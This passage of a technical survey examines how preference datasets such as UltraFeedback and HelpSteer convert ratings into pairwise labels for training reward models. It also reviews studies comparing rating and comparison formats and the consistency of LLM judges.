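The error explains little of the disagreement between the two scores. Even if each of the 2,000 examples belonged to a different prompt and changed its winner, they would affect only 3 per cent of the prompts, whereas Argilla's winner differed for 50 per cent. Correcting the scores does not make the two versions interchangeable, and pairs computed before the correction remain unchanged unless someone runs the script again.

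### Which response loses

After choosing the winner, Zephyr's script picks the rejected response at random from the other three. Tunstall and colleagues preferred this to always taking the lowest-scored response because it makes the pairs more varied and harder to learn. They describe the rejected response in one passage as any of the remaining three and in another as a random lower-scoring one. The difference matters when GPT-4 gives two responses the same top score, because under the first rule the script can label one of them better than the other.

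If the script that converts ratings into pairs breaks tied ratings at random, the false labels will roughly cancel out over many prompts. If it always picks the first response in a list sorted by the model that wrote each one, the labels will systematically favor some models.

Including the top response in every pair has a larger effect, even with no ties and a perfectly consistent rater. Suppose the same four language models answer every prompt, and the rater ranks them, from best to worst, B, A, C, D on 30 per cent of the prompts and C, A, D, B on the other 70 per cent. Model A always comes second, while model B comes either first or last.

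The script never chooses a response from A, so A loses every pair in which it appears. B wins 30 per cent of all the pairs in the file and loses about 23 per cent. A reward model that recognizes each model's style will therefore score B above A, although the rater put A ahead of B on 70 per cent of the prompts. If the script had used all six pairs for each prompt, A's average win rate would have been 67 per cent and B's 30 per cent.

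This reversal comes from pair selection alone. Real responses vary much more than those in this example, and a network can learn what makes a particular response good instead of which model wrote it. Still, a rule that rewards only first place could plausibly favor responses from erratic models over those from reliably good ones.

Argilla's first version also picks one rejected response at random. A later version, listed in Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo*, pairs the chosen response with all three others. This triples the labels but does not remove the bias, because the script still never pairs the other three with each other. UltraRM's training set, which averages 5.3 pairs per prompt, largely avoids the bias.

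### What later users change

Recent projects often reuse UltraFeedback's pairs but filter or relabel them. *MAPES* kept 43,080 binarized pairs that had complete ratings, an overall preference for the chosen response and at most 6,000 tokens. It then assigned each pair to the aspect on which the chosen response outscored the rejected one by the most, and dropped pairs in which the chosen response led on no aspect. If aspects tied, it used the first of them in a fixed order that began with helpfulness. Every method in the paper's comparison trained on the same 21,828 pairs.

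This filter changes which comparisons remain but never swaps the chosen and rejected responses. It also hides trade-offs. If a chosen response leads by three points on helpfulness and trails by two on truthfulness, the pair goes to the helpfulness expert, and the truthfulness expert gets no data showing that the rejected response was more truthful.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* keeps UltraFeedback's pairs but replaces all their preference labels with those of PairRM, a model that compares two responses directly. It does this to label old and newly generated responses by the same standard. GPT-4's ratings then affect only which responses are paired.

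Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels in five open datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the model scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80 per cent of pairs. They suggest that some choices were arbitrary or between nearly identical responses, and they criticize GPT-4's scores and the simple averaging of HelpSteer's ratings. But two of the four datasets are mixtures from several sources and had similar rates, so the result does not identify averaging as the cause, and the reward model also makes mistakes.

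*Helpful or Safe* rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with 73.0 and 74.6 per cent of the labels, but a model that scored only safety agreed with 45.2 per cent. That is close to chance, so the labels seem to carry little information about safety, rather than a strong preference for unsafe answers. UltraFeedback has no separate rating for safety, so an average of its four aspects counts safety only where those aspects happen to reflect it.

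### Ratings from people

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets use human raters. In the first, from 2023, annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA trained its early HelpSteer reward models to predict these ratings without converting them into pairs. Other developers did convert them, including Ivison and colleagues, who averaged the aspect ratings to build 9,270 pairs.

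Verbosity makes this average harder to justify than UltraFeedback's, because a higher verbosity rating means a longer answer, not necessarily a better one. Suppose answer A is rated one point lower than answer B on helpfulness, two points higher on verbosity, and the same on everything else. A wins if the script averages all five ratings, but B wins if it leaves verbosity out. NVIDIA gave verbosity a negative weight when it combined the predicted ratings into one score.

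HelpSteer2 (2024) has two responses per prompt. At least three people rated each response, and up to five did when the first raters disagreed. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. Rounding can only create ties, but dropping the outlying ratings can reverse the order of two responses. If five raters give A ratings of 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0 and all give B a 2, B has the higher mean, 2 to 1.8. With only the three closest ratings, A leads 3 to 2. This reversal is an improvement if the two zeros were careless, but not if they reflected a real fault that the other raters missed.

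A later extension of HelpSteer2 added direct comparisons. After rating both responses, annotators chose among seven preference options, which included three strengths in each direction. NVIDIA again averaged the three closest answers and rounded the result. With strengths of 1, 2 and 3, one strong dissenter cannot overturn the other two raters, because two weak preferences against one strong one average to 1/3 in the dissenter's favor, which rounds to a tie. The combined strength was then used to weight each pair in the scaled loss.

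NVIDIA dropped the aspect ratings from HelpSteer3's preference data in 2025 and asked people only to compare responses. Its datasets had moved from ratings, to ratings and comparisons, to comparisons alone. Training a reward model on HelpSteer3 doesn't require converting ratings into pairs, but it still requires merging the judgments of people who disagree.

### Rankings and votes

Collecting comparisons directly is the older practice. OpenAI's labelers ranked four to nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose training recipe shaped most later work. Each ranking produced up to 36 pairs, and the reward model trained on all of them together. A single labeler's ranking contains no cycles, and using every pair avoids the bias of always selecting the top-ranked response. Anthropic's helpfulness dataset also consists of direct human comparisons, with 118,263 pairs in the version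 used for UltraRM.

Other pairs come from numbers that nobody intended as ratings. The pairs in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) are online comments compared by their community scores. When Cui and colleagues added SHP to UltraRM's training data, they kept only pairs in which one score was more than twice the other, with at most five pairs per post.

This rule treats smaller leads as ties, and it measures leads as ratios, which depend on where the scale starts. Scores of 12, 5 and 3 give two pairs, 12 against 5 and 12 against 3. If every comment had three more points, only the second pair would remain, because 15 is less than twice 8. The rule can delete a label but never reverse one. It does leave some responses with more comparisons than others, as does the selection of winners in the binarized versions of UltraFeedback.

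### Where normalization does occur

UltraRM's training includes a normalization step. Cui and colleagues used the margin loss, with the difference between two responses' scores as the margin. Because they mixed datasets with different scales, they rescaled the margins to lie between 0 and 1. They did this after the winner of each pair was fixed, so the rescaling could not change a label. It could affect the fitted scores only by changing how much weight conflicting labels had relative to each other.

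A better-known kind of normalization belongs to a later stage. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt and a trained reward model scores them. The algorithm then standardizes the scores within the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

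This normalization depends on the set, but it preserves the order of the scores, as z-scores do for a single rater. It also doesn't change the reward model or its training data.

The order of the responses could change if a developer scored several qualities separately, standardized each score within the group and then added them up. This would be the same reversal that z-scores can cause in aspect ratings, but it would affect the signal that trains the language model. If the developer reused the combined scores to label new preference pairs, the reversal would carry over into the next reward model.

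The table summarizes the published pipelines. In it, "Average win rates" refers to the reversals that can occur when a reward model merges conflicting labels, even if every label is correct.

| Dataset | Source of judgments | Aggregation | Normalization before labelling | Ties | Pair selection | Possible reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, as used for UltraRM | GPT-4, four aspects | Equal-weight mean | None | Probably dropped | Most of the six pairs per prompt | Uneven relabelling of the scale; average win rates |
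| UltraFeedback, Zephyr's version | GPT-4, probably the overall score | None | None | Accounts conflict | Winner against one random other | Pair selection |
| UltraFeedback, Argilla's versions | GPT-4, four aspects | Equal-weight mean | None | Unclear | Winner against one random other, or against all three | Pair selection; uneven relabelling |
| UltraFeedback, filtered for *MAPES* | GPT-4, overall preference and four aspects | Largest lead on any aspect | None | Fixed order of aspects | Binarized pairs that pass the filter | Pair selection |
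| HelpSteer, as paired by Ivison and colleagues | People, aspect ratings | Mean | None | Unclear | 9,270 pairs | Treatment of verbosity; uneven relabelling |
| HelpSteer2, ratings | People, five aspects | Mean of the three closest ratings, rounded | None | Rounding creates some | Two responses per prompt | Leaving out dissenting raters; choice of aspect weights |
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, comparisons | People, direct comparisons | Mean of the three closest answers, rounded | None | Rounding creates some | Two responses per prompt | Average win rates |
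| SHP, as used for UltraRM | Community votes | Total score | None | Drops pairs with a ratio of 2 or less | At most five pairs per post | Unequal numbers of comparisons |
| InstructGPT | People, rankings | None | None | Unclear | All pairs in each ranking | Average win rates |

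## How far converted ratings disagree with direct comparisons

The published scripts do not normalize ratings within a prompt, but their labels can still differ from the ones people would give in a direct comparison. Studies since 2023 have found large differences. Much of the disagreement consists of ties, some is noise, and the rest seems to arise because people and models judge a response differently when they see it next to another one. The conversion itself contributes mainly by turning small differences into ties.

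### Breaking down the 60 per cent

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, were the first to systematically compare the two formats for training language models. They had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 rated responses one at a time from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared them in pairs, giving 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 500 of the pairs both ways. Thirteen workers gave only ratings and another thirteen gave only comparisons. Four workers judged each response or pair.

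The researchers then converted the ratings into labels and checked them against the direct comparisons. The table shows how often each combination occurred, as a percentage of the 500 human pairs and of 42,000 GPT-3.5 pairs.

| Label from ratings | People: tie | People: first | People: second | GPT-3.5: tie | GPT-3.5: first | GPT-3.5: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 27.7 | 14.7 | 15.0 |
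| First is better | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| Second is better | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 4.4 | 6.9 |

The preference derived from ratings matches the direct comparison for 41 per cent of the pairs judged by people and 42 per cent of those judged by GPT-3.5, hence the paper's headline figure of about 60 per cent disagreement. That figure includes pairs where only one method gives a tie. For people, 45 per cent of pairs are of this kind, and 14 per cent have opposite winners. For GPT-3.5, the figures are 49 and 9 per cent.

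Pairs for which the ratings and the direct comparison give opposite winners matter more for a reward model than ties in the ratings, which only remove a label. Converting the ratings would produce labels for 59 per cent of the human pairs. Of those labels, 46 per cent match the direct comparison, 30 per cent are for pairs judged a tie in the direct comparison, and 24 per cent contradict it. For GPT-3.5, 21 per cent of the labels contradict the direct comparison.

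Much of the human disagreement may be noise, since the raters and the comparers were different people. Bansal and colleagues measured ordinary disagreement by checking one worker's comparison against the majority of three others, counting half a match when only one side was a tie. Agreement was 62.7 per cent. Ratings and comparisons agree 63 per cent of the time when the table's one-sided ties are counted the same way, so changing the format reduced agreement no more than changing the worker did. The format could still have had some effect, because each label in the table combines three workers' judgements and should be less noisy than a single worker's.

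GPT-3.5's ties arose differently, because its comparison prompt did not offer a tie. The researchers recorded one whenever the model changed its choice after they swapped the order of the responses. These ties, 47 per cent of all pairs, therefore show sensitivity to order rather than a judgment that the responses were equally good. GPT-4 did somewhat better in a small test, where its converted ratings disagreed with its direct comparisons 50 per cent of the time.

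Human ratings and direct comparisons contradicted each other more often when the two responses were similar in quality, but they also did so when the responses were further apart. The average gap between the two responses' ratings was 1.58 points when both methods picked the same winner and 1.28 points when they picked opposite winners.

The workers' explanations suggest that some applied different standards. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, with strict rules on its length and wording. The raters gave a short response a 4 and a longer one a 2, mostly because the longer one broke more rules. Two of the three comparers preferred the longer response, one because it made more sense and the other because the short one was "kind of boring". Such cases are hard to generalize from, and the paper's abstract describes nearly the reverse pattern, in which raters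 reward dense responses and comparers prefer accurate ones.

### Whether the conversion changes the reward model

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings, using regression, and another on its pairwise comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss. Each model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new prompts. Human judges compared these picks, and randomly chosen Alpaca responses, with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The random responses won 33.9 per cent of the time, the rating-trained model's picks 39.2 per cent, and the comparison-trained model's picks 45.1 per cent.

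The order reversed when the judges rated each response on its own and the higher rating won. The rating-trained model then improved on a random response by 5.0 points and the comparison-trained model by 4.3. This 0.7-point gap could easily be chance, since a win rate over 553 prompts has a standard error of up to 2 points. There is stronger evidence that the comparison-trained model's 5.9-point lead disappeared when the judges changed format.

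These two reward models were trained with different losses as well as different data. To control for the loss, the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained on them with the same loss as the comparisons. The reward models in this experiment were versions of RoBERTa-Large, a smaller network, and GPT-3.5 was the judge. The table gives the win rates of the best-of-64 picks against DaVinci-003.

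| Training data | Loss | Judged by comparison | Judged by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Regression | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| Ratings converted into pairs | Bradley-Terry | 45.0 | 46.0 |
| Direct comparisons | Bradley-Terry | 47.3 | 42.0 |

The models in the last two rows learned from the same kind of label with the same loss. Even so, the model trained on direct comparisons does better than the one trained on converted ratings when GPT-3.5 compares responses, and worse when GPT-3.5 rates them. The conversion cannot have reversed any labels, because one rater gave both ratings in each pair on the same scale. It did discard the 57 per cent of pairs with equal ratings, but a smaller training set would not explain why the better model depends on the form of evaluation. Most likely, GPT-3.5 favored different responses when it scored them separately than when it compared them directly.

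Comparing the first two rows comes closer to isolating the effect of conversion, because both models were trained on the same ratings. Converting the ratings raised the win rate by 1.1 points under one evaluation and lowered it by 1.7 under the other. Both changes are within sampling error and smaller than the 2.3- and 4.0-point gaps between converted ratings and direct comparisons.

Another test also suggests that the disagreement comes from the judgments rather than the conversion. Annotators saw both responses in a pair together and rated each from 1 to 7. Bansal and colleagues converted these ratings into labels in the same way as the separate ratings, yet the two sets of labels disagreed on 58 per cent of 500 pairs. This result is relevant to UltraFeedback's aspect ratings because GPT-4 also gave those side by side.

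GPT-3.5 supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts in the control experiment, so the results show only how one model judges, although the main experiment found a similar pattern with human judges. The control also did not average over raters or aspects or use set-dependent normalization, the steps that can reverse a label. It therefore rules out the simplest conversion as the cause but does not test conversions that use those steps.

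### When the same people rate and compare

In NVIDIA's extension of HelpSteer2, the same annotators rated two responses and then compared them, which avoids one weakness of the Bansal study. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the preference. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5 per cent still had a consistent preference for one response, which would have been lost if preferences had been derived from the ratings.

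The correlation probably understates how much the formats differ. Annotators who have just given one response a 4 and the other a 2 may feel obliged to prefer the first, and NVIDIA kept only the three most similar answers for each pair. The Bansal study is biased toward overstating the difference, because its disagreement also includes differences between two groups of workers. The effect of format on careful annotators who work independently probably lies between the two results.

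Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model by regression on the helpfulness ratings of the same responses. It scored 93.0 on RewardBench, against 92.7 for the model trained on comparisons with the scaled loss, the best of the three pairwise losses described earlier. With about 3,000 test pairs, that difference is too small to mean much. Ratings can therefore train a reward model about as well as comparisons can, if the developer trains on them directly instead of converting them into preferences. A model trained first on the ratings and then on the comparisons with the scaled loss reached 93.7, which suggests that each kind of data contains information the other lacks.

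None of the published scores is for a Bradley-Terry model trained on converted HelpSteer2 ratings. Wang and colleagues write that such labels were "comparatively lackluster" in early experiments, but give no figures. They suspect this is because people have different expectations when they rate responses individually. The conversion itself could also be responsible, because it loses any preference between equally rated responses.

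Two later projects studied scoring and comparing in another way, by using only pairwise comparisons to train models that score one response at a time. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model that writes an assessment of a response and then a score with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs. At 8 billion parameters, the model that writes assessments scored 84.3 on RewardBench and 78.7 on RM-Bench, while the Bradley-Terry model scored 86.3 and 70.3. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar model, trained on HelpSteer3's comparisons, came close to leading models that compare responses directly. It ranks 16 responses with 16 scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 120 judgments. Neither project trained on ratings, so the results concern what a reward model should output and provide little evidence about converted labels.

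### How often model judges contradict themselves

Language models now supply many of the ratings and comparisons in preference data, and several studies have measured how well the two agree. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 10,800 pairs of responses to questions from two benchmarks. Each model scored the responses from 1 to 5 and also compared each pair in both orders. Scores and comparisons conflicted for 23 per cent of pairs with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 28 per cent with GPT-4o and 37 per cent with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. As in the Bansal study, a tie in one method but not the other counts as a conflict.

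Part of this conflict comes from how the scores are calculated. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score, but the usual method reports only a single whole number. When the researchers instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, the conflict rate fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent for the larger Llama model and from 28.0 to 25.5 per cent for GPT-4o. The scale was the same, so the improvement came from reading the scores more finely, presumably because this broke many ties. Combining the averaging with scores out of 100 lowered GPT-4o's rate further, to 24.0 per cent, but raised the Llama model's slightly, to 17.9 per cent.

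Wang, Song and colleagues also used the finer scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on pairs chosen with ordinary scores from 1 to 5 won 20.9 per cent of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge. It won 24.2 per cent when the pairs were chosen with the finer scores. Correcting for response length reduced the gain from 3.2 points to 1.4. The experiment changed both the scale and the way of reading it, so we can't tell which change helped. It also trained a language model without a separate reward model, so we don't know whether a reward model would benefit.

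Conflicts are much more common when the responses are similar. For *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, which is closer to how developers sample responses for training. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places, and the percentage in which its scores disagreed with its comparisons.

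| Judge | Easy: order changes verdict | Easy: scores disagree | Hard: order changes verdict | Hard: scores disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 31.5 | 25.0 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 22.3 | 43.6 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 29.8 | 50.2 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9 | 53.8 | 46.4 | 61.6 |

Unstable comparisons cannot explain all of the disagreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most stable comparisons of the thirteen judges, yet its scores disagreed with its own comparisons on two thirds of the hard pairs. Coarse scores probably account for much of the rest, because judges often give similar answers the same score.

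The judges' standards may also shift from pair to pair. When a judge first wrote one set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair, order effects fell by 16 per cent. Human verdicts also vary. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 of the questions, with a different student judging each order, and the verdicts conflicted for 14.5 per cent of the easy pairs and 33.2 per cent of the hard ones. A single comparison that contradicts a converted label is therefore weak evidence that the label is wrong.

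### Which format to trust

Direct comparisons are better than ratings at finding small but real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs by both rating and direct comparison, then checked the verdicts against reference scores supplied with the data. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values.

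| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain over random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |

If the scores had tied as rarely as the comparisons but were still right 75 per cent of the time when they picked a winner, their accuracy in the third row would have been about 74 per cent. Ties therefore account for roughly two thirds of the gap. GPT-5 could often detect differences that its scores did not show. Where the scores tied but the reference did not, direct comparison almost always produced a winner, and that winner was right 78.5 per cent of the time.

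Converted scores can still be fairly accurate. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a 2026 paper, converts scores on a 1-to-5 scale into preferences and checks them against human labels on five benchmarks. Average accuracy was 67.8 per cent for eleven open models and 80.0 per cent for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Showing the judge a reference answer raised these figures to 73.6 and 81.7 per cent, so better judgments can improve the labels without any change to the conversion.

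Separate scores are more reliable than direct comparisons when responses differ in style but not in quality. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of responses from the benchmark MT-Bench and had a language model rewrite the less preferred one. The new version was more assertive, wordier or more flattering, but had the same content. Four open models then judged the pairs again. The rewriting flipped about 35 per cent of their direct comparisons but only 9 per cent of the preferences inferred from their scores.

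In a second test, both responses followed all of a prompt's formatting rules, and the judges were told to consider only those rules. Scores correctly tied for 85 to 93 per cent of the pairs, but direct comparisons tied for only 2 to 7 per cent. When scoring, the judges reliably identified responses that broke the rules, even those with an assertive tone, so the scores were not too coarse to show a difference. Direct comparisons became much less accurate when the response that broke one or two rules was the assertive one.

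The extra decisions that comparisons produce are mostly right when the responses really differ, but can be arbitrary when they don't. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing winners between responses whose scores differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and that the winner often changed when the models judged such pairs again. Similarly, in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), one judge of spoken answers gave louder and normal versions of the same speech identical average scores but preferred the louder version in 59 per cent of comparisons.

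A developer who needs to distinguish between several good responses from one model therefore has reason to collect direct comparisons. Scoring each response separately is safer for checking whether it follows a clear rule, and a tie may then be correct.

### The effect of a third response

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a third response changes a judge's preference between two others. They asked Llama 3 models to rank three UltraFeedback responses and then replaced one of them. The order of the other two reversed in 7.1 per cent of cases with the 70-billion-parameter model and 10.5 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter one. When the replaced response came first in the prompt instead of last, the rates rose to 13.5 and 17.0 per cent.

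The models ranked the responses directly, with no divisor, so the judgments themselves changed. The result supports the earlier concern about rating four responses together, although these judges gave rankings instead of ratings and were weaker than GPT-4. The strong effect of position also suggests that some of the changes had little to do with the quality of the third response.

### The experiment that is missing

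None of these studies holds a set of ratings fixed, changes only the normalization, and counts the flipped labels or tests the resulting reward models. Landesberg comes closest, by sorting GPT-5's existing scores into 20 levels. This barely changed the tie rate or the quality of the selected responses, but the scores already had only about 20 different values. The probability averaging in *TrustJudge* changes how a score is read, but doesn't divide it by anything that depends on the other responses. So the size of the Belton-Gear effect in real preference data is unknown.

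A first test would need only the ratings already in UltraFeedback. A researcher could label each pair by comparing the raw averages of the two responses' four aspect ratings, label it again after dividing each rating by the sum, maximum or spread of that aspect's ratings within the prompt, and count the labels that change. Deleting one response from each prompt and repeating the calculation would show how many of the remaining labels depended on it.

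Many of the flipped pairs would probably be close calls, where either label is defensible. To find out whether the flips matter, the researcher would have to train a reward model on each set of labels, using the same pairs and loss, and test both models on human comparisons not used in training.
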